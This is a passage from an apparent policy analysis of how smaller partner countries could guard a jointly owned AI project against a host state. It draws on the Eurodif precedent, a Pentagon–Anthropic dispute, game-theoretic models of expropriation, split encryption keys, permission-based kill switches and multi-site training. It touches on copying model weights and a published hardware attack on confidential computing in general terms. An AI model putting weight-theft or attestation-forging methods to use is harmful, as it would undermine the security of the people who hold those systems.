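In Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The project would legally own the models, but the United States would control the land, the electricity supply and the border around its half. The company that trained the models would probably be American-owned, since Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both proposals would spread data centres across several countries and give the partners keys or shutdown switches.

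The host would also have legal powers over the project. Bostrom lists several that the US government already has over private companies, even when it owns no shares in them. It can require security clearances and place its own staff in a contractor's buildings. It can limit foreign investors' votes and their access to information. The Defense Production Act lets it make companies prioritize its orders.

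Vernon's host was usually a poor country that needed foreign money and skill. The United States, as host of a joint AI project, would start with most of the money, several of the leading companies and half of the computers. It could also build AGI without partners, probably well enough that, in Opp's model, no deal would hold.

The partners might join even if they expected the host to rewrite the agreement, because staying out could be worse. A mining company that distrusts a government can keep its money, but Forethought warns that countries outside an American project risk "total disempowerment" at worst.

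A host with a majority may not need to rewrite the treaty. Niger, as a minority shareholder in SOMAÏR, had to seize the rest of the company to get control. The United States could outvote its partners on anything outside Forethought's list of major decisions, which does not mention budgets, senior staff or the site where each model is trained. It could therefore send the newest training runs to American data centres every year without breaking the treaty.

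The United States would still have reasons for restraint. Forethought expects it to want foreign researchers, help with the costs and priority access to advanced chips, and it also needs its partners as allies. American courts can also restrain a president, and Guriev and colleagues found that governments under such limits were less likely to nationalize oil.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

The closest precedent for a minority share in a sensitive plant on a powerful country's soil is Eurodif, a company founded in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. The plant was in France, and Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran helped to pay for it. An old report that FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes gives the shareholdings:

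| Shareholder | Share of Eurodif |
|---|---|
| France | 28% |
| Italy | 25% |
| Sofidif (60% French, 40% Iranian) | 25% |
| Belgium | 11% |
| Spain | 11% |

Iran therefore indirectly owned 10 percent of Eurodif. France owned 43 percent, but it controlled 53 percent if its majority in Sofidif let it direct all of Sofidif's votes. The 53 percent is almost the same as the American share in Forethought's plan.

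According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output, and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. The plant started up that year, but Iran never received any uranium from it.

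Iran withdrew from this deal, so France did not force worse terms on it as a host does to a mining company. But the plant and Iran's money were both in France when the two sides began to dispute them. Iran wanted its loan back, and French companies wanted compensation for cancelled orders. The case report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) records that the companies asked French courts to let them seize the repayments due to Iran.

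Some of Iran's leverage came from outside the contract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported that French officials hoped settling the loan would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon. Under a late 1986 agreement, France repaid $330 million and the two governments sent the loan dispute to arbitration, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

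France and Iran settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got back 1.6 billion dollars in all. American consumer prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so the money was worth much less than what Iran had lent. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to supply it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that Iran still owned 40 percent of Sofidif, but that under the 1991 agreements it had no right to enriched uranium or to the technology. France was also blocking Iran's dividends at the time to comply with UN sanctions.

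America's closest allies are much less likely to fall out with it as badly as Iran did with France. Still, Iran and France were on good terms when Iran made the loan, and the relationship collapsed within about five years. Forethought's temporary treaty could last until 2045. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A government shut out of an AI project could similarly try to develop its own AI, but it would have to catch up with models that kept improving.

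Eurodif's partners were also at a disadvantage when the company was working normally. French law alone governed it, whereas Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company, operated under an agreement among Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Only France had access to Eurodif's enrichment technology, which Arms Control Today points out could make it hard for the other partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new technology. For the same reason, governments that vote on whether to deploy an AI model would need their own experts to examine it first.

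### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without buying or seizing any of it. The Pentagon did this in 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

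The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On February 24, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

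The government argues that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the armed forces needed full access to any model in their sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

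The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority considered what Anthropic does, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

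Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

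This was a dispute between a customer and a supplier, and the government took no property. But Hegseth's complaint would also apply to a joint project. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and Forethought's plan would give the smaller founders a veto over some uses of the models. If four of them blocked a military use, the US government could still pressure the American company that ran the models.

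Anthropic's restrictions were also purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Partner governments would have the same problem with any model running on the host's military computers. American courts would probably help them less than they helped Anthropic, which won in California by invoking constitutional rights that a foreign government might not be able to claim.

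### Would investors defend the partners?

Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to take over successful AI companies. He thinks these companies could be more vulnerable than arms manufacturers because they may make huge profits while employing few people. He proposes letting influential people in the United States and abroad own shares, so that they would lose money if the government took the company. Multinational companies have long brought prominent local families into projects in countries with unreliable courts. The foreign carmakers in Mexico gained similar protection from local businesses that depended on them.

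Technology trade associations, investors, retired military leaders and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court still refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it in September. The case only partly tests Bostrom's argument, because he is counting on investors to influence politicians, and judges are supposed to resist that kind of pressure.

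A more serious difficulty is that American investors might defend their own shares but not those of foreigners. Suppose Americans own 60 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and foreigners own the rest. If the government nationalizes the company at half its value, the American shareholders lose $300 billion and will resist. If it instead makes the foreigners sell their shares to the Americans at half price, the Americans gain $200 billion. Some might still object for fear that other countries would treat American investments the same way, but they would have much less reason to resist.

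Investors also care mainly about profit, while a partner government may care more about how the host uses the models. A large military contract could raise the share price even if the partner opposed it. Bostrom's approach therefore seems likely to protect a partner's dividends better than its influence, and to work best against a seizure that would hurt American and foreign shareholders alike. Bostrom also suggests that the company keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, where the US government could not easily seize them.

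## Copied model weights and the one-time gain from seizure

Keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, as Bostrom suggests, would leave the partners with a working model if the host seized the rest. But the host could keep a copy too, because weights are computer files and anyone who can read them can copy them. It could then go on using a model that its partners had helped to pay for.

### How weights differ from an oilfield

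When Venezuela took control of the Orinoco projects, the oil companies lost what Venezuela gained. But a government that copies a model's weights leaves the original files in place, and its partners can keep running them. The partners may not discover the copying for months, if ever, whereas Niger's seizure of the SOMAÏR mine was obvious.

A government that has copied a model can also benefit from it without finding a buyer, by using it in its own ministries, laboratories and armed forces. This leaves no shipment for a foreign court to block. Niger, by contrast, has struggled to sell the uranium it seized, partly because buyers risk being sued.

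The host also cannot convincingly give the copy back. If an arbitrator orders a state to return a mine, everyone can see whether it has done so. A state could hand over one set of model files and promise to delete any other copies, but its partners could not search every drive on its territory to check. Even after a settlement, they would have to assume that it still had the model.

### What it takes to run a copy

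Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on November 5. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to the cloud company Spheron, the files take up 1.56 terabytes, the same as its predecessor, Kimi K3. They would fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 21 minutes.

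Running the model takes much more equipment. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran it for 64 dollars an hour. Running it continuously at that rate would come to about 560,000 dollars a year, which almost any government could afford.

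But one running copy can do only a limited amount of work. CoreWeave, which also rents out computing power, fits up to nine copies of Kimi K3 on a rack of 72 chips. At eight chips per copy, a government with 800,000 suitable chips could run 100,000 copies. The stolen files are therefore far more useful to a state with large data centres than to one without, and of little use to a state that can neither buy nor rent the chips. In Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

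### Adding the copy to the host's condition

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the host keeps its word if t + δV ≥ r. Its payment this year, plus today's value of its future under the deal, must at least equal the output it could seize. A host that would also keep a working copy of a model has more to gain from a break, so its condition becomes

t + δV ≥ r + K

Here K is the present value of everything the host could do with the copy after the break. K depends on how many chips the host has, and it shrinks as newer models overtake the copy. This extension is only an illustration and does not appear in Thomas and Worrall's paper, where K stands for the capital stock.

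In their earlier example, a project yields an average surplus of 1 a year, and the host could seize output worth 4 in a good year. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the partners give the host the whole surplus by paying it 2 in each good year. Those future payments are then worth 10 at the start of next year, or 9 today. In a good year, keeping the deal is worth 2 + 9 = 11 to the host, and breaking it is worth 4 + K. The deal fails if K exceeds 7, which equals seven years of average surplus.

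If the copy is worth less than 7, the partners can keep some of the surplus, but the host's share rises quickly with K.

| Value of a copy (K) | Smallest payment per good year | Host's share of the average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 82% |
| 7 | 2.00 | 100% |

The partners therefore give up part of the surplus because the host could copy the model, even if the host never breaks the deal. If the host received 52 percent of the surplus, the American share in Forethought's plan, the deal would fail once K exceeded about 1.7. An ordinary model that newer ones overtake within a year or two is unlikely to be worth seven years of the whole project's surplus, but it could more easily be worth 1.7 years.

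The usual remedy in the model is to invest less, so that the host has less to seize. That barely helps here, because it reduces r but not K. In a steady deal, cutting the yearly investment from 1 to about 0.67 raises the limit on K only from 7 to about 7.4. A cheaper project might produce an AI model less worth copying, but the partners would also have a worse model.

The limit also rises steeply with the host's patience, from 2 at δ = 0.8 to 17 at δ = 0.95. If the host expects its partners to come back after a break, on terms worth 3 to it today, the limit at δ = 0.9 falls from 7 to 4.

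### Seizing the site, copying in secret and shutting partners out

A host can take advantage of its partners without sending soldiers to the data centre.

| What the host does | What it gains | When the partners find out | What the partners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes the site | The chips, the current output and a copy of the model | At once | Any data centres and copies abroad |
| Copies the weights in secret | Use of the model without the partners' consent | Perhaps never | Their own use of the model |
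| Shuts the partners out | Sole use of the model | When their access stops or worsens | Their shares, and what their staff learned |

The condition above applies only to open seizure. A host that copies the weights in secret can keep collecting its payments, and it loses the future of the deal only if its partners find out. Suppose that future is worth 9 today and the chance of discovery is 10 percent. The expected loss is then 0.9, so the host gains by copying if the extra uses are worth more than 0.9. A deal that would withstand open seizure up to K = 7 may give almost no protection against a secret copy.

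The host might want such a copy for a military use that its partners had voted against, or as insurance in case the project broke up. The copy would also improve the host's outside option in every later negotiation. If the partners did discover that somebody had copied the weights, they might not be able to tell whether the host or an outside state did it.

Shutting partners out gives the host a lead over them, which a copy alone does not. Bostrom expects that a host government may restrict foreign sales of AI products because of their military value, and may even keep the most capable systems from its own citizens. The partners would still own their shares, much as Iran kept its stake in the French enrichment venture without any right to the uranium.

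A host could start by giving its partners each new model a few months late, citing security tests, and then lengthen the delay. It would keep receiving their money and their researchers' help, and they would struggle to say when it had broken the agreement. For a host that already has a majority of the votes, this seems more likely than open seizure.

### How well laboratories can protect weights

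The better a laboratory guards its weights, the harder it is for a state to copy them in secret. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organization RAND. Level 1 protects against amateurs, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 5 is for a laboratory that a state has made a priority target. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights.

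Frontier AI companies are well short of level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts them at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, thought most were still moving from level 2 to level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. Both are outside estimates, because the companies do not publish their levels. By both estimates, most of the companies could not count on stopping a capable state determined to get the weights.

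Level 5 is still a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national American programme to reach it, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centres at that level. They aim to stop attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of anything publicly known.

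Protecting the weights would still leave much of what a laboratory knows unprotected. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but RAND points out in a later report that insights into how to build better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads. These insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A host whose citizens did much of the research would keep them after a break even if it never obtained the weights.

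These security levels describe attackers who have to break in, but a host government can use its legal powers to put its people inside and, in the end, send the police. A national programme like the one Nevo proposes could keep other states out while giving the host's agencies a larger role. So even a laboratory at level 5 might not protect the partners from the host.

Putting more of the partners' people inside the project would help the partners watch the host, but it would also mean more people could leak the weights. Forethought lists weaker security as a possible drawback of having more countries in the project, and Bostrom makes the same objection to an international laboratory with staff from all over the world.

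### When a host might see no future to protect

The limit of 7 assumes that the host still wants something from its partners next year. Forethought is worried about a moment when it might not, and gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. Suppose a new model promised a lasting military or economic lead. The host might conclude that it would never again need its partners' money or researchers. The value of future cooperation, δV, would then fall to zero, and the condition would become

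t ≥ r + K

In the example, the partners can pay at most 2 and the host can seize output worth 4, so the deal fails even if the copied weights are worth nothing. This is the problem with a final year that is known in advance, when Thomas and Worrall expect that a host "would certainly expropriate".

Forethought suggests that at such a moment, algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year and the economy could start doubling every year. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. A government with that view would have less reason to think it could permanently do without partners.

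The prospect of such a moment can weaken the deal years in advance. If cooperation has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming permanently worthless to the host, the host acts as if δ were 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the limit on K falls from 7 to about 2.3. If the chance is above about 26 percent a year, the deal fails even without a copy.

That calculation leaves out one reason for patience. A host that needs its partners' help to build the decisive AI model will want to keep them until it is ready, like the president in Christensen's model who holds back at first. The partners could therefore infer little from years of good behaviour about what the host would do once it had the AI model.

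### Why the host might still keep the deal

Nobody can be sure in advance which model will bring a lasting lead. Suppose a copy of the newest model is worth 50 to the host if the model is decisive and 1 if it is not, and the chance that it is decisive is 10 percent. The copy is then worth 5.9 on average, and seizure is worth 9.9 including the output of 4. Keeping the deal is worth 10.1, because there is a 90 percent chance that the future payments still matter, so the host does slightly better by keeping it. If the chance of a decisive model rises to 20 percent, seizure is worth 14.8 and the deal only 9.2. Uncertainty protects the partners only while the host thinks a decisive lead is unlikely, and the host can learn more by testing the model before it acts.

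The partners could also retaliate. Bostrom notes that, as a last resort, they could seize the data centres on their own territory. Forethought lists threats that other countries might make to stop the United States from building AGI alone, including cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war. A penalty worth 5 to the host would raise the limit on K from 7 to 12. But most of the founders in Forethought's plan are allies that rely on American protection, so a threat to attack American data centres would be hard to believe. A threat to stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines would be more credible.

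A lead is also less valuable if rivals are close behind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on realistic computer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 58.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) found that Kimi K3 had also been close to the best models when it came out. The gap was wider on some harder tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 43.5 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, against 53.3 for Claude Fable 5.

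As long as anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, a copy of the project's model is worth only what it adds to the free one. But Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is "decisively ahead of other competition". If it succeeded, the partners would lose much of the protection that close rivals give them.

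Finally, the host could already use the model lawfully as a member, so seizure would add only the uses that membership does not allow. If full control of a copy is worth 9 and membership gives the host 6 of that, seizure adds 3. Bostrom expects a host government to want full access to the most capable models once they matter for national security, and a project that granted this access would leave the host little reason to seize anything.

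The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over just two remaining restrictions, which suggests that even a few can matter. The veto that Forethought's plan gives the smaller founders would restrict the host much more, because it could keep a model from being used at all. The host would gain more by escaping a stronger veto.

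## Dividing keys, model weights and computing sites among member states

Partners who cannot outvote the host might still stop it from using the project alone. They could each hold part of the key that unlocks the model, make the data centres shut down unless enough members approve, or put much of the computing in their own territory. Each of these measures would reduce what the host could gain by breaking the agreement, the right-hand side of Thomas and Worrall's condition.

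### Splitting a key

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme that is now a standard way to divide control of a secret. A set number of key-holders out of a larger group must act together to recover the secret.

Suppose three members hold shares of a secret number, 42, and any two shares should be enough to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 17, and adds it to the secret once for the first member, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 59, 76 and 93. If the first and third members compare shares, the difference is 34 over two steps, or 17 a step. Subtracting 17 from 59 gives 42. The first member alone knows only that the secret plus some unknown number is 59, which could be true of any secret. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the secret.

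On a graph, the three shares are points on a straight line, and any two of them determine the line. To require six members out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine, so five shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, distributing parts of them to the nine founding members and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agree, "if technically feasible". Six founders would have to agree, so any four could block decryption. The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the weights with one short key and split the key among the founders.

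This rule counts each founder once, whatever its voting share, so New Zealand's consent would matter as much as that of the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 don't include the United States. An American government would probably object. The project could give the United States a veto by splitting the key in two stages, giving it one half and dividing the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could rebuild that half.

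The members could lose up to three shares and still decrypt the weights. If four founders lost or destroyed theirs, nobody could decrypt them again. The members would also have to generate the key jointly, because any government that created it alone could keep a copy.

### Why the weights are exposed when the model runs

To run a model, a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips' memory, where whoever controls the machines may be able to read them. Training is even harder to protect, because every step produces new weights in readable form, and a host could copy them before they are encrypted, without any key shares.

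Divided keys protect stored models, such as a finished one that the members have agreed not to deploy yet. They do little to protect a model once it is running in the host's data centres, when the host would probably most want to take it.

Cryptographers can split the computation as well as the key, so that several computers run a model together and none of them sees the weights. This is still far too slow for a large model. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes on three servers to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many parameters.

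Confidential computing is much faster. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It can also send a signed report, called an attestation, of what software it is running. The members could agree on a program that runs the model but cannot export the weights. Each member's computer would then release its key share only to chips that proved they were running that program.

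Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-centre chips since the H100, and the slowdown for running large language models can be only a few percent. Cloud customers use it mainly to protect their data from the cloud company's staff and from other customers. Protecting data from a government that physically controls the building is much harder. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. They could then make unprotected Nvidia chips appear to be protected. Intel and AMD, which made the processors, say their designs do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

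A host would have months to try such methods, and it might be able to order the chipmaker to help. In Bostrom's main example, the host is the United States, where Nvidia, Intel and AMD are based. Confidential computing would make secret copying by a few employees much harder, but the partners could not yet rely on it to stop the host government.

Dividing the keys does not stop the host from using the model where it is. If the agreed program answers questions from the host's armed forces, the host doesn't need its own copy of the weights. To stop that use, the partners would have to be able to switch the model off.

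### Data centres that need permission to run

Bostrom suggests that M countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would keep operating as long as at least N messages arrive.

Bostrom's design, in which the machines run only while they keep receiving permissions, is safer for the partners than a switch that waits for an order to stop. A host could block a stop order by cutting the data centre's outside connections, but under Bostrom's design this would also cut off the permissions and shut the machines down. Each permission would need a date or serial number, or the host could record old ones and replay them.

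With nine members and a minimum of four messages, the data centres stop if six members withhold theirs, because only three messages can then arrive. If five withhold, the other four can keep everything running. In general, with M members and a minimum of N messages, M − N + 1 members must withhold theirs to cause a halt.

| Minimum number of messages | Members who can halt the project together | Members who can keep it running together |
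|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

The minimum of four messages matches Bostrom's example, in which any two-thirds of the members can halt the data centres. But it gives the partners less power than Forethought's rule for decryption. If the United States broke the agreement, it would need only three other members to keep the machines running. Its intelligence-sharing partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be more than enough. The other four founders, which Forethought chose for their role in making chips, could refuse to decrypt a model but could not stop one that was already running. If the minimum were six messages, they could also stop a running model.

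### Deadlock and coercion

A higher minimum number of messages makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of failing to send its message on a given day, because of a power cut or a cyber attack. If the project needs all nine messages to keep running, it stops about one day in twelve. If it needs only six, it stops about once in 2,000 years. That second figure assumes the failures are unrelated, but a damaged undersea cable or a diplomatic crisis could stop several members from sending their messages at once.

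A member that can halt the project alone can demand payment to keep it running. If a shutdown costs 50 million dollars a day, that member can demand almost 50 million a day to keep sending its message, and each of the other eight can do the same. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one of them could use the switches alone, the project would have this problem. When six must act together, the demand is harder to make because the host only has to win over one of them.

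The host can use the same weakness when it breaks the agreement itself. It could offer a wavering partner better access to the model, or threaten that partner with tariffs or the loss of military protection. A government might vote against the host in a meeting but hesitate to shut down its most valuable data centres during a crisis.

A halt would also hurt the partners, who would lose the model's services and their share of the income, so they would probably not use the switch over a small breach, such as receiving a new model a month late. The threat to use it would be more credible after an open seizure, when they would have little left to lose.

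### Could the host replace the hardware?

How long a shutdown lasts depends on where the switch is. If it is a separate device that controls the electricity supply, the host's engineers could probably bypass it within days. A lock built into each chip, which stops the chip from working without fresh permissions, would be much harder to remove. The host might have to find a flaw in the lock, force the manufacturer to issue new software, or replace the chips.

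A host with a large computing industry may find it easy to replace the project's data centres. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. If the United States were the host and copied the weights before its partners shut down the project's data centres, it could run the model in other data centres at home, but a small host country with few other chips could not.

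Even a temporary shutdown could change the host's decision. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the deal failed if a copy of the model was worth more than 7 to the host. Suppose a copy is worth 10 if the host can use it at once, but only 5 if it must first spend a year getting around the switches, because newer models have come out by then. The host would then do better to keep the deal. Switches that the host could eventually get around would therefore be enough, as long as they delayed its use of the copy for long enough.

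### How spare capacity abroad restrains a host

The host also has less leverage if its partners can do the work elsewhere. *Tax Competition When Governments Lack Commitment* (Janeba, 2000) analyses a company that builds plants in two countries before their governments set taxes. With only one plant, the company would face the obsolescing bargain in its simplest form, but with two plants and some spare capacity, it can move production to whichever country taxes it less.

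Barton's *Government Collusion in Janeba's Model of Multijurisdictional Tax Competition* restates the model for a company with a fixed number of customers. Suppose the company can sell 100 units a year, earns one dollar on each before tax, and can make up to 70 units in each of two countries. It must then make at least 30 in each country, however high the tax there. Each government can therefore count on 30 dollars, and the company expects to keep the other 40.

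| Capacity in each country | Total spare capacity | Expected taxes in both countries | Left for the company before building costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If each country could supply the whole market, the governments would compete for production by cutting their taxes to zero. To get this protection, the company must build twice the capacity it needs. If capacity costs 30 cents a unit, two full plants cost 60 dollars and leave a profit of 40 dollars. A single plant would cost only 30 dollars, but its host government would take all the income. The extra plant is worth building if capacity costs less than 50 cents a unit.

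An AI project might get this protection more cheaply, because its spare chips need not be idle. Data centres abroad could run existing models for customers in ordinary times and switch to training new ones if the host made unreasonable demands. The project would lose some income during the dispute but could continue its research.

Janeba's company itself decides where to produce, but in Forethought's plan the American majority could decide where to train, so the partners would need a say in that decision too.

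The restraint fails if the hosts cooperate. Barton shows that when each country can supply the whole market, both governments can tax away all the income and split it. A government that undercut the other would get 100 dollars instead of 50 for one year and then nothing, because the other would retaliate. It has no reason to undercut if its discount factor is at least 0.5. In an AI project, the countries with data centres might similarly agree to favour themselves over members that had contributed only money or researchers.

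### Copies at every site

Spreading sites across countries divides the chips much better than it divides the model. If five countries each have a fifth of the computing power, a host that seizes its own site gets a fifth of the chips, but it also gets the whole model if every site has a complete copy of the weights. The other partners still have the model, but keeping a copy at every site means protecting five sites from spies instead of one.

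The usual way to train one model at several sites, called data parallelism, requires a complete copy of the model at each site. Each site trains its copy on different data, and the sites then exchange updates to keep the copies alike. In conventional training, they exchange updates at every step, which takes a lot of bandwidth. A method called DiLoCo lets each site take up to several hundred steps between exchanges.

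Engineers can instead divide the model, with its first layers at one site and later layers at another. Data then pass through each site in turn, and no site needs the complete model. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way over the internet, compressing the data passed between layers by up to 100 times.

Splitting the model's layers among countries is attractive for joint ownership because a host that seized its site would get only part of the model. Like the segments of the space station, the parts would be of little use separately. But the partners would also lose the use of the model unless they had a spare copy of the host's layers. Every user's question would also have to travel through several countries.

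Dividing a model's layers among sites need not make training slower than copying the whole model to each site. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on equipment at Meta that included up to 500 kilometres of fibre. Copying worked better for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Dividing the layers could be faster for models made of many "experts", only a few of which work on each token. Many of the largest models, including Kimi K3, are of this kind. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model can be trained with its layers divided among countries.

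### Training one model across distant sites

Companies have made rapid progress in training models across several sites, but no published run combines frontier scale with long distances and slow connections. Li and colleagues describe Meta's very large runs in neighbouring buildings. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test over much longer distances. *DiLoCoX* (2025) and *Covenant-72B* (2026) used bigger models and slow connections.

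| Source | Size of run | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Over 100,000 chips | Dedicated links between buildings | Routine use since Llama 4, with high use of the chips |
| Douillard | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| *DiLoCoX* | 107 billion parameters | 1 gigabit per second | Training feasible |
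| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion parameters | Ordinary internet | Broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size |

In Google DeepMind's simulations of eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and the new method needed 0.84. The resulting models scored almost the same on a set of tests, 64.4 percent with conventional training and 64.1 percent with the new method.

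Epoch AI expects a larger loss of quality. From earlier DiLoCo experiments, it calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, matching the result of a 1 trillion dollar run at one site would take 1.5 trillion dollars' worth of computing across eight. But in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful loss with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and report that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. The loss for a frontier model could be anywhere between these estimates.

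With enough fibre, the sites could exchange updates at every step and avoid the loss of quality. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that uses 10 gigawatts of electricity at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. It would take at most 5 percent longer than training at one site. The network would cost about 410 million dollars, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

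Training one model across several sites is harder for the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal because oceans separate some of them. Each link in Epoch AI's plan carries 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 training steps, they would need about a hundredth of that bandwidth, which one cable like MAREA could carry. The project would then have to accept whatever loss of model quality DiLoCo, a method for training with infrequent updates between sites, causes at that scale.

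Training can also survive the loss of a site. In the method that Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested, a central computer combines updates from whichever groups of chips respond, so the others can keep training when one fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. Brief interruptions do little harm. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found in simulations with a very small model that the final error rose by about 2.4 percent when sites missed a tenth of the exchanges.

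If the host seized its data centres, the partners could continue training at the others. But the host would also have a complete copy of the model, and with half of the project's chips it could continue training too. Technology that lets training continue without all the sites therefore makes each side less dependent on the other.

### Urenco's plants and centrifuges

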